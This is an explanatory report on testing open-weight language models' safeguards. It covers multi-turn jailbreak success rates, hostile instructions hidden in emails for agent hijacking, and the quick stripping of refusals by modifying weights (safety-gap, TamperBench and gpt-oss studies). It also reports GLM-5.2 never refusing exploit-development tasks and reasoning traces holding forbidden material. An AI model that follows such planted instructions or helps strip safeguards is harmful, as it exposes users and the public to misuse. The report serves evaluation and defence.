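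CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a version with 8-bit rather than 16-bit weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. It used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt and maximum reasoning, and added no filters, so that the setup would match a self-hosted copy. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

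A mistake in the set-up can look like a finding about safety. If the chat template is wrong, the model may produce confused text that a grader counts as a refusal. If the length limit is too low, a long answer may stop before it reaches the harmful part. Testers can catch such errors by reproducing a score that the developer has already published. CAISI did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The set-up affected CAISI's scores on several other mathematics benchmarks, which were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer.

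Matching a science score shows that the model is running properly, but not that its refusals are intact. The engineer would do better to reproduce the developer's refusal score as well. Often she can't, because the developer hasn't published one or, like OpenAI for gpt-oss, hasn't said which system prompt it used.

The tester should save every request, answer and setting. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reanalyse earlier jailbreak studies and found the saved data inadequate, so they had to run new experiments.

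### Plain requests and known jailbreaks

It makes sense to begin with plain requests because they take little effort to run, and if a model answers them, nobody needs a jailbreak. CAISI tested hacking safeguards with 30 single-message requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made the purpose explicit because many hacking tasks are also legitimate security work, and a model could reasonably help with an ambiguous request.

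The tester then repeats the requests with known jailbreaks. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. An average over all 30 would have understated the danger, since an attacker can look up which ones work and use only those.

But picking the most effective attack can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a tester tries 31 attacks on 20 scenarios each, and every attack works 5% of the time. There is about a 91% chance that at least one attack will succeed three or more times by luck. The tester would report a success rate of 15% or higher for an attack that really works 5% of the time. CAISI avoided this problem in its agent-hijacking test by choosing the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measuring its success rate on another.

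A fixed list of requests and jailbreaks gives every model the same test, so it is good for comparing models or checking whether an update has made one worse. But it becomes less useful over time, because developers can train their models to refuse the listed attacks, deliberately or by accident, without making them better at resisting new ones.

### Conversations and adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, a person or program revises the attacks based on the model's answers. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran both adaptive and non-adaptive tests on eight open-weight models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so they have an interest in finding that models need extra protection.

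For the fixed test, researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from Cisco's private database. For the adaptive test, they had another language model pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The attacking model used five broad strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation, and adjusted its messages as it went. The average attack success rate was 13% for single prompts and 64% for conversations.

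Conversation may wear guardrails down, but it also gives the attacker more chances. Someone with seven independent chances, each with a 13% probability of success, would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. The turns of a real conversation are neither independent nor all attacks, so this calculation does not show that extra chances alone account for the result. A fairer comparison would allow the single prompts as many tries as the conversations had turns.

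The size of the adaptive test is also unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations "across all models", but testing 96 aims with five strategies would require 480 conversations per model. If 499 was the total for all eight models, each had only about 62, and the margin of error for the lowest rate, 26%, would be roughly 11 percentage points. If each model had 499, the margin would be about four points.

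Even so, a deployer whose users hold conversations should test the model over several turns. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a later study of closed models, also found that attack success rates were low for single prompts and rose over several turns. Cisco suggests reporting both rates.

The result of an adaptive test depends heavily on the attacker. Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, both to write the attacks and to score the answers. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often. To show how its results depend on effort, CAISI plots the best attack found so far against the number of candidates tried, with the median and spread of five separate runs. A deployer can see from such a graph whether a model failed almost at once or only after a long search.

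Fixed lists are better for ranking models, and adaptive tests are better for estimating what a determined attacker could do. A low score on an adaptive test is reassuring only if the attacker was competent and had enough time.

### Testing a model that uses tools

Agent hijacking needs a different kind of test because the harm is usually an action rather than an answer. CAISI built a simulated workplace where the model used tools to handle invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid hostile instructions in this material and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's task, partly or completely. The public attacks covered all twelve combinations of four malicious tasks and the three kinds of material. The adaptive attacks covered only one task and one kind of material.

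If the clinic wants its chatbot to read patients' letters, the engineer can build a small version of this with fake letters and a fake appointment system. She should also include letters with no attack in them and check that the model still books the right appointment, because a model that ignores every instruction in a letter is very hard to hijack but not very useful to the receptionist.

### What people find that programs miss

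Experienced testers are good at inventing attacks and at guessing which ones will work together. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares random search with expert guidance on four closed models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. On the least robust model, the 1,000 random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks and the 500 expert-guided attacks yielded 385.

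FAR.AI also reports how much it cost to find a working attack. The cost was about $58 for one model. For two others, FAR.AI could give only a lower bound of $14,200 because the search found no working attack. A cost is easier to compare with what a particular adversary might spend than a percentage is, but it depends on the testers' skill and tools as well as the model.

People also notice things that a program may not look for. A nurse could recognise that a calm, well-written answer about medication was dangerous, or write test questions in the half-finished sentences that patients use.

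Programs can make many more attempts than people can, so they are more likely to find rare faults. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a person who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing one, but a program that makes 5,000 has more than a 99% chance. The program can also repeat the whole test after every update, which would be tedious for a person.

The two work well together. The nurse could spend an afternoon writing questions, and the engineer could then run them on all ten candidate models. Researchers have reused human attacks in a similar way. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a list of 995 items taken from conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. But a fixed list can't be adapted to the model's answers during a test, as a human tester's questions can.

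### Existing test sets and tools

A small deployer can save time by starting with existing sets of requests, but many of the best-known sets are from before 2025 and are largely outdated for current models. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which collects individual answers from many benchmarks, marks several as saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish well between models.

HarmBench was once a standard jailbreak test, but Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated. According to the lab's *HarmBench*, the original version wrapped its harmful requests in 16 attack methods. The results the lab now shows come from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many benchmarks on many models, and HELM sends the requests without those attacks. Readers should therefore check whether a high HarmBench score comes from a test that included jailbreaks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an older test of over-refusal,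 also marked as saturated, that pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones that look similar.

Newer test sets also have limits. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that its AILuminate test uses artificial single prompts, not sustained conversations.

| Test set | Contents | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | Saturated; useful as a quick check |
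| XSTest | 450 harmless and unsafe prompts | Saturated; useful as a quick check |
| AILuminate | Artificial single prompts on a set list of hazards | Broad comparison, but no conversations |
| FORTRESS | Over 1,010 adversarial prompts with harmless twins | Security and crime, with over-refusal |

For its index, Artificial Analysis uses adapted versions of FORTRESS and three other public tests, along with its own set of common adversarial techniques. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

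Public requests let anyone check a result, but they can also end up in training data. Keeping requests private avoids this, which is why Gray Swan does so for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, though outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. Scale AI compromises by publishing 500 of the FORTRESS prompts and withholding others. The clinic can likewise use a public set to compare its results with other people's and a private set, never posted online, to make its decision.

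Free software can send the requests, store the answers and apply a grader, but the tester still has to define what would be harmful in a clinic. CAISI ran its agent tests with Inspect, a framework from AISI. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak are two other open-source tools for automating attacks.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose the model refuses all 30 of the engineer's harmful requests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model that fails nearly one request in ten therefore still has about a 5% chance of passing. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, she would need 59 requests without a failure, and to rule out one above 1%, she would need 299.

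The usual formula for error bars is misleading when a test finds no failures. It sets the margin of error at 1.96 times the standard error, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of requests. With no failures the standard error is zero, so the formula implies that the true failure rate is certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the formula also performs poorly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did so even less often.

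They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code. If the model fails three requests out of 30, the usual formula gives a range from −0.7% to 20.7%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%, which is still very wide but includes only possible values.

Comparing models takes more requests. Suppose one candidate fails 5% of the time and another 10%. The engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% risk of seeing one when there is none. With separate sets of requests, each model needs approximately:

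*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 requests per model, she would miss the difference nearly three times in four.

She can reduce the number by giving both models the same requests. About 150 would be enough in the best case, where every request that defeats the better model also defeats the worse one. Real models won't overlap completely, so she will probably need more than 150, but fewer than if she gave each model different requests.

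Rewording the same questions is a poor way to reach the total number of prompts. If 430 prompts are ten versions each of 43 questions, the answers within each group of ten will tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 430 prompts give about as much information as 78 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual error bars also fail for small tests with grouped questions, even after a standard correction. For larger tests, NIST proposes statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

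The clinic cannot write 431 requests for every harm it can imagine. It would do better to test two or three serious harms properly than to test twenty with 30 requests each.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A model can therefore look quite safe when tested with one attempt and very unsafe when tested with 50.

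Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may almost never succeed, however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed easily. The four hypothetical models below each have a 2% attack success rate on the first attempt, averaged over 100 requests.

| Chance of success on each attempt | Requests that succeed within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 44% |
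| 20% for ten requests, zero for the rest | 10% |
| 100% for two requests, zero for the rest | 2% |

The tester cannot distinguish between these models using an average after one attempt. They have to repeat each request several times and look at how the successes are distributed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between zero and one with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests that succeed within *N* attempts is then approximately:

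1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, it is about 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance, nearly all would succeed within 100 attempts.

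Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Attackers also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and caused 157,308 failures, a rate of 2.8% per message. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded if each message had an independent 2.8% chance. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once. Many of the rest may have given up after a few messages, but skill must account for some of the difference.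 Attackers also learn from refusals, so a good tester's later attempts are more likely to work than the first.

A tester who ignores these budgets can draw the wrong conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method had an 89% success rate and another had 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one scored answer. In their own experiment, they sent requests with no jailbreak to an older Llama model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

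The tester must also decide how to count repeated attempts. Usually a request counts as a successful attack if any attempt succeeds, which suits harms that a single bad answer can cause. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds. For a request with a 50% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success but only a 0.1% chance of ten successes. The strict rule measures how dependable an attack is, but it would be a bad choice for the clinic, where even one set of self-harm instructions is unacceptable.

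The engineer can base the number of attempts on the number the chatbot allows. If the chatbot ends a session after five refused requests and limits new sessions, five attempts is a reasonable start.

### Grading the answers and reporting the result

Before anyone reads the answers, the engineer should write down what counts as a failure. A simple grader looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but a model can apologise and then answer anyway, or agree to help and produce nonsense. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. FORTRESS uses a panel of language models to grade answers against a separate marking guide for each prompt.

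Graders make mistakes, so a person should check a sample of passes as well as failures. For the clinic's most serious harms, a nurse or doctor could read every answer.

The grader may also need to read the model's intermediate reasoning. The cloud company Ubicloud found cases where this reasoning contained forbidden material even though the final answer stayed within the rules. A test that grades only the final answer would pass these cases. That is fine if users never see the reasoning, but not if the chatbot displays it or stores it where they can find it.

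A useful report answers the same six questions that a deployer should ask of a model card, and adds the sampling settings, the source of the requests, the number of attempts and the counting rule. The result for one harm might then read:

> We asked the model 300 self-harm questions once each, with the clinic's system prompt and no filters. A nurse judged nine answers harmful (3.0%; 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6%). The model also refused 12 of 300 harmless questions on the same subjects (4.0%; 2.3% to 6.9%).

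The intervals account only for chance in which questions the clinic asked, not for a nurse's misjudgement, a wrong chat template or an attacker more inventive than the tester. Asking 3,000 questions instead of 300 would narrow the intervals, but if all 3,000 were plain requests, the clinic would still not know how well the model resists jailbreaks.

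## Judging by the worst case: guardrails that the holder of the weights can remove

The clinic's 300 self-harm questions measure what patients can get out of the model by typing to it. People who judge by the worst case are concerned instead with whoever holds the weights and can modify them so that the model no longer refuses. A 3% failure rate shows very little about what that person could get out of the model, because they can remove the refusals before asking the first question.

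The argument is strongest for catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. If the clinic's chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the harm is limited to that patient and the clinic can fix the fault. A biological weapon could kill thousands of people even if only one person builds it, and that person can choose whichever model helps most. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them onerous. The developer also can't recall the weights after releasing them. If all this is right, the main concern is how much the model could help someone once it has stopped refusing.

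Suppose one model refuses 99% of requests about weapons but could guide a novice through most of the work, while another refuses 60% but can provide little more information than an encyclopaedia. The first would do better in a red-team test, but its release should worry a government more. Gray Swan publishes, for 54 models, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with biological weapons. That figure describes guardrails that an attacker has to get past if the model is hosted but can remove if the weights are public.

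### How often people remove refusals

Removing refusals takes little time or skill. Financial Times journalists removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their May 2026 report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer.

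The same report has the most widely quoted figures on altered models. The developer of one program for removing refusals told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads in total. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in his program looking popular. The number of models is at least plausible, since Casper and colleagues also refer to thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. The download count does not measure how many people are involved, because one person or automated system can download a model many times.

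Neither figure measures harmful use. Some people presumably want an altered model to write violent fiction, or because the original refused reasonable requests they made for work. The evidence of harm is clearer for images than for text. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Google told the Financial Times that the removal of refusals is a known challenge for all open models, and that it tests its own rigorously before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do and does not release one that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. As that person describes it, Meta's policy is consistent with much of the worst-case argument because it depends on capability. Its effectiveness depends on whether Meta measures what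 the model can do as released or as someone might alter it.

### How few developers test for it

In 2025 most leading developers seemed to test their models only as released. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what three of them had published. Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen-2.5, apparently done with the model's refusals intact. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations.

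A larger review suggests that practice had not improved much a year later. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and do not account for the risks specific to open weights. It proposes a set of "proportional evaluation" (PE) approaches and uses them to assess the practices behind 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family fulfilled PE1 to PE4, while most fulfilled none of them.

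The review measures how developers evaluate their models, not how dangerous the models are. A family of very small models might fulfil none of the approaches and still be harmless because it can do so little. But for a large model, the result leaves a government with no evidence for or against a danger, much like the clinic with DeepSeek's model card.

### Measuring the safety gap

The obvious test is to remove the model's refusals and then see what it can do. Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its refusals intact and the same model without them.

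Ideally they would have asked each model for real help with weapons and had experts check the answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one would be a risk in itself. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with, as judged by another language model. If *A* and *C* stand for accuracy and compliance, the safety gap is:

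*A*(after) × *C*(after) − *A*(before) × *C*(before)

The researchers ran this on two families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose with size, from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95% while accuracy hardly changed, which shows that Meta's safety training had made the models refuse without reducing their ability to help.

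The gap therefore widens as models grow. At 90% compliance, for example, the smallest Llama model would score about 0.50 (0.55 × 0.90) and the largest about 0.77. With refusals intact, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, regardless of size, so someone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was about as safe as the smallest. The Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

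The absolute scores are less reliable than the trend. Each question on the knowledge test has four options, so a model that knew no biology would get about a quarter of them right by guessing, and at 95% compliance it would score 0.24 for "dangerous capability". Choosing the right option is also very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. They also found that one way of removing refusals lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another did no noticeable damage.

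The gap can mislead anyone who treats it as a safety rating. A model trained without refusals would have a safety gap of zero, because there would be nothing to remove. Llama-3.3-70B complied with more dangerous requests before removal than the other models in its family, and that alone made its gap narrower. Someone deciding whether to release a model should look at its score after the guardrails are removed. The gap is useful for showing how far a test of the released version would have underestimated the danger.

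### OpenAI's modified gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most ambitious published test of this kind on gpt-oss before releasing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used its best training methods to make modified versions as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system built for the purpose.

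In the safety-gap study, Dombrowski and colleagues removed the refusals and measured the knowledge that remained. OpenAI went further by also trying to add skill, as a well-funded attacker might.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model could reach the level that its safety policy calls "High" in either field, and whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either. The modified versions also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI found that at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might slightly increase biological capability, and say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish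 the weights.

A negative result is more convincing when the attacker is strong, and few attackers could match OpenAI's equipment and staff. But OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model. Outside experts reviewed the work, which helps, but OpenAI still made the decision.

The test dates from August 2025. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since then, but the tools and training data that someone could combine with them have improved, so the limit OpenAI measured may now be too low. The comparison with other open-weight models has probably become more favourable to OpenAI. Given the short lag that Epoch AI measures, the best open-weight models now match closed models much newer than o3, so they would be a better starting point for an attacker than gpt-oss.

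For the same reason, the result shouldn't reassure anyone about open-weight models in general. It applies to one model, which later models have surpassed, and the developer of each stronger model would have to repeat the work.

A developer that asked only OpenAI's second question, what a release adds to the models already available, could keep releasing more dangerous models indefinitely, provided its competitors did too. If ten releases in a row each raised the best open-weight score on some dangerous skill by two points, each developer could truthfully say that its model did not substantially advance the frontier, yet the score would have risen by 20 points. OpenAI's first question avoids this problem because it uses a fixed threshold.

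### Do any models resist?

The worst-case argument would not apply to a model that kept its refusals under attack. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model among 21 open-weight ones in *TamperBench*, a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, and found none.

The researchers tried nine kinds of modification on each model, usually with 40 trials of each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. From each set of trials, they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, a search for harmful answers can produce a model that agrees to everything but is no longer useful. In one such search, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

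All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 within the limit. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a more limited check of two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so their size did not seem to protect them.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes its sample as 21 of the most popular open-weight models, which makes it sound broader than it was. Five are hardened variants of a single Llama model, and others are earlier and later stages of the same model. None has more than 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. It would be surprising if the largest current models resisted what none of these smaller ones could, but the study didn't test them.

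Answers also score higher for being convincing, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct. A small model may explain something dangerous without refusing, but get it wrong. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can remove refusals, but much weaker evidence about how much harm they could then do.

The worst-case evidence comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. FAR.AI contributed to the safety-gap study and this one, and Stephen Casper co-wrote this study, the RAND review and the paper on open technical problems. Agreement among these papers should therefore count for less than agreement among unconnected researchers. The overlap is no reason to doubt the measurements, especially as the Financial Times got a similar result itself.

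### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to train refusals that survive modification, a property called tamper resistance. The five hardened Llama variants were examples of this. The most successful of them lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the training also greatly reduced its general performance. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

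Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to each of three models. Two lowered the Llama models' scores on the general test to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing among ten options, and the attacks still mostly worked. Four others barely changed the average result of malicious attacks on two of the three models.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, where one of them, after some tuning, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still let the score reach at least 0.82. Such a defence might stop someone who gives up quickly, but it will not stop a determined attacker.

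Claims about such defences need checking by someone other than their inventors. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. Hossain and colleagues, citing the review by Casper and colleagues, say that when other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. If the developer filters the relevant documents out of the training data, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains less. Casper and colleagues describe several experiments from 2025 in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one, by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

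Filtering training data has not always worked. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that tests by Wallace and colleagues found the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filtering, and complain that model cards seldom disclose how much data the developer removed. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's modified model could browse the web, which would let it look up material that the filter had removed.

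Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can give lasting protection when it removes an entire scientific field, but not when it targets narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filters, or whether a model trained only on harmless documents could still work out something harmful from them.

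Hacking is probably the hardest skill to filter out. Finding a flaw to repair it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding one to break in, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two as an open question. Filtering hacking skill out of open-weight models would also have deprived Hugging Face's investigators of the help they got after the break-in. For the foreseeable future, then, filtering is a better defense against biological weapons than against cyberattacks.

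Some researchers doubt that ignorance makes a model safe, even where filtering works. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a filtered model might be "naive" and fail to detect that someone was using it for a malicious purpose. This matters more for a hosted chatbot than for stolen or downloaded weights, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals whether or not the model detects misuse. Filtering also doesn't help the clinic with its main worry, because a chatbot with enough information about medicines to answer patients' questions about safe doses also has some information about unsafe ones.

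The 2026 tampering study found that trained refusals failed in every model it tested. It did not examine filtering, so it does not prove that no lasting safeguard is possible.

Because a release can't be undone, Casper and colleagues also recommend that developers release models in stages. A developer could first offer limited access through its own service, watch for unexpected uses, and change the safeguards or cancel the release if necessary. This does not protect the weights after they are published.

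### The reply: most users cannot touch the weights

However, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by iAfrica, that whoever hosts an open-weight model needs to know how it behaves by default. The host's customers can only send the model prompts, so how well it refuses matters in practice and can be measured.

Kolter's company is in the business of testing default behaviour, so he presumably thinks it important. He also co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, which calls tests on tampered models necessary. These positions are compatible because each kind of test concerns a different attacker.

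The tampering results support him in a way, because a test that removes every model's refusals also hides differences that matter to a deployer. After modification, the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored within 0.04 of each other, so a clinic choosing among them could learn almost nothing from those scores. Before modification, they differed widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64, whereas most of the Llama models in the safety-gap study, which used a different test, complied with fewer than one dangerous request in twenty.

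People who hold the worst-case view could answer that good default behaviour gives a false sense of security. A government that sees a model refuse 99% of dangerous requests may not ask what happens when the refusals are gone. That is a fair complaint about how people use the figure, and the remedy is to ask both how often the model refuses by default and what happens without those refusals. The complaint is not a reason for the clinic to pick a model that refuses less.

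Default behaviour also affects many more people. Even if the claim of 13 million downloads of altered models is accurate, Fortune reports that Alibaba's models alone were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the difference is so large that most copies in use must still have the refusals their developers gave them. Those refusals are the safeguard that matters for harms that add up across millions of ordinary conversations, such as bad answers to people in distress. The proportion of altered copies hardly matters for a catastrophe that needs only one person.

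### Which argument applies to which decision

A deployer or a government can choose which evidence to use by asking who will be able to change the weights as a result of its decision.

| Decision | Who could do harm as a result | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: publish the weights? | Anyone who downloads them | Capability without refusals, against a fixed threshold and against existing models |
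| Government: restrict a release? | The same people | The same, plus default behaviour for everyday harms |
| Clinic: use this model for patients? | Patients, and outsiders who can plant text | Refusals, over-refusal and resistance to hijacking on the clinic's own copy |
| Company: put its own private model inside a phone app? | Customers who extract the weights | Capability without refusals, because the company is in effect publishing the model |

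If the clinic turned down a well-behaved model because someone elsewhere could remove its refusals, it would give up a good chatbot without making anyone safer. Any other open-weight model would have the same weakness.

A developer would be equally wrong to defend a release by citing low attack success rates. Those rates may be accurate, and good news for every clinic that installs the model, but they don't measure what the most dangerous downloader could do with it.

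The worst-case figure does have one use for a deployer, which is to set an upper limit on how bad a single failure can be. When a jailbreak succeeds, the patient gets whatever the model can produce without its refusals. If two candidates refuse equally often and answer patients equally well, the clinic should prefer the one with less knowledge of subjects no patient needs to ask about. A clinic could rarely measure this itself, because removing a model's refusals and testing the result takes skills that its only engineer may not have, and would leave a dangerous copy on the clinic's server. Deployers therefore have to get this measurement from developers or independent testers.

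## What independent tests found, and how it compares with developers' own accounts

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, it called the model the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's closed models. Z.ai reported no results for hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards, and according to The Next Web it published no safety framework for the model. A deployer would therefore have had to class all of GLM-5.2's guardrails as "not mentioned".

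CAISI (2026) released test results on all three subjects on 17 July, when the model had already been available for a month. Some results were better than a suspicious reader would have guessed from the missing documentation, and others were worse.

### Checking the claims Z.ai did make

Independent tests can also check what developers did report. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on the science and mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used to check its own set-up, so those scores seem reliable. CAISI found less support for Z.ai's broader claim about coding.

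On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than either of the models Z.ai had compared it with.

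PortBench's questions are not public, so no developer could have trained a model on them. That may be why GLM-5.2 did worse on it, though the tasks are also different. Z.ai limited its claim to "standard coding benchmarks", so the claim could be accurate and still lead a buyer to overrate the model. Safety scores could mislead buyers in the same way if a developer reported only results from well-known public tests.

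### What CAISI found where Z.ai had reported nothing

Z.ai had published no figure of its own for anything in this table.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, with and without a public jailbreak |
| 10 exploit-development tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
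| Agent hijacking, best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Agent hijacking, adaptive attacks | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones |
| Hacking ability (ExploitBench) | 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 |

The first two results seem to conflict. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, even with the public jailbreak that worked best against it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might have gained little.

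The exploit tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Nobody tells it that the attack is for a criminal. CAISI measured refusals by counting how many messages the model completed, up to a limit of 300, before it or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused during the ten tasks.

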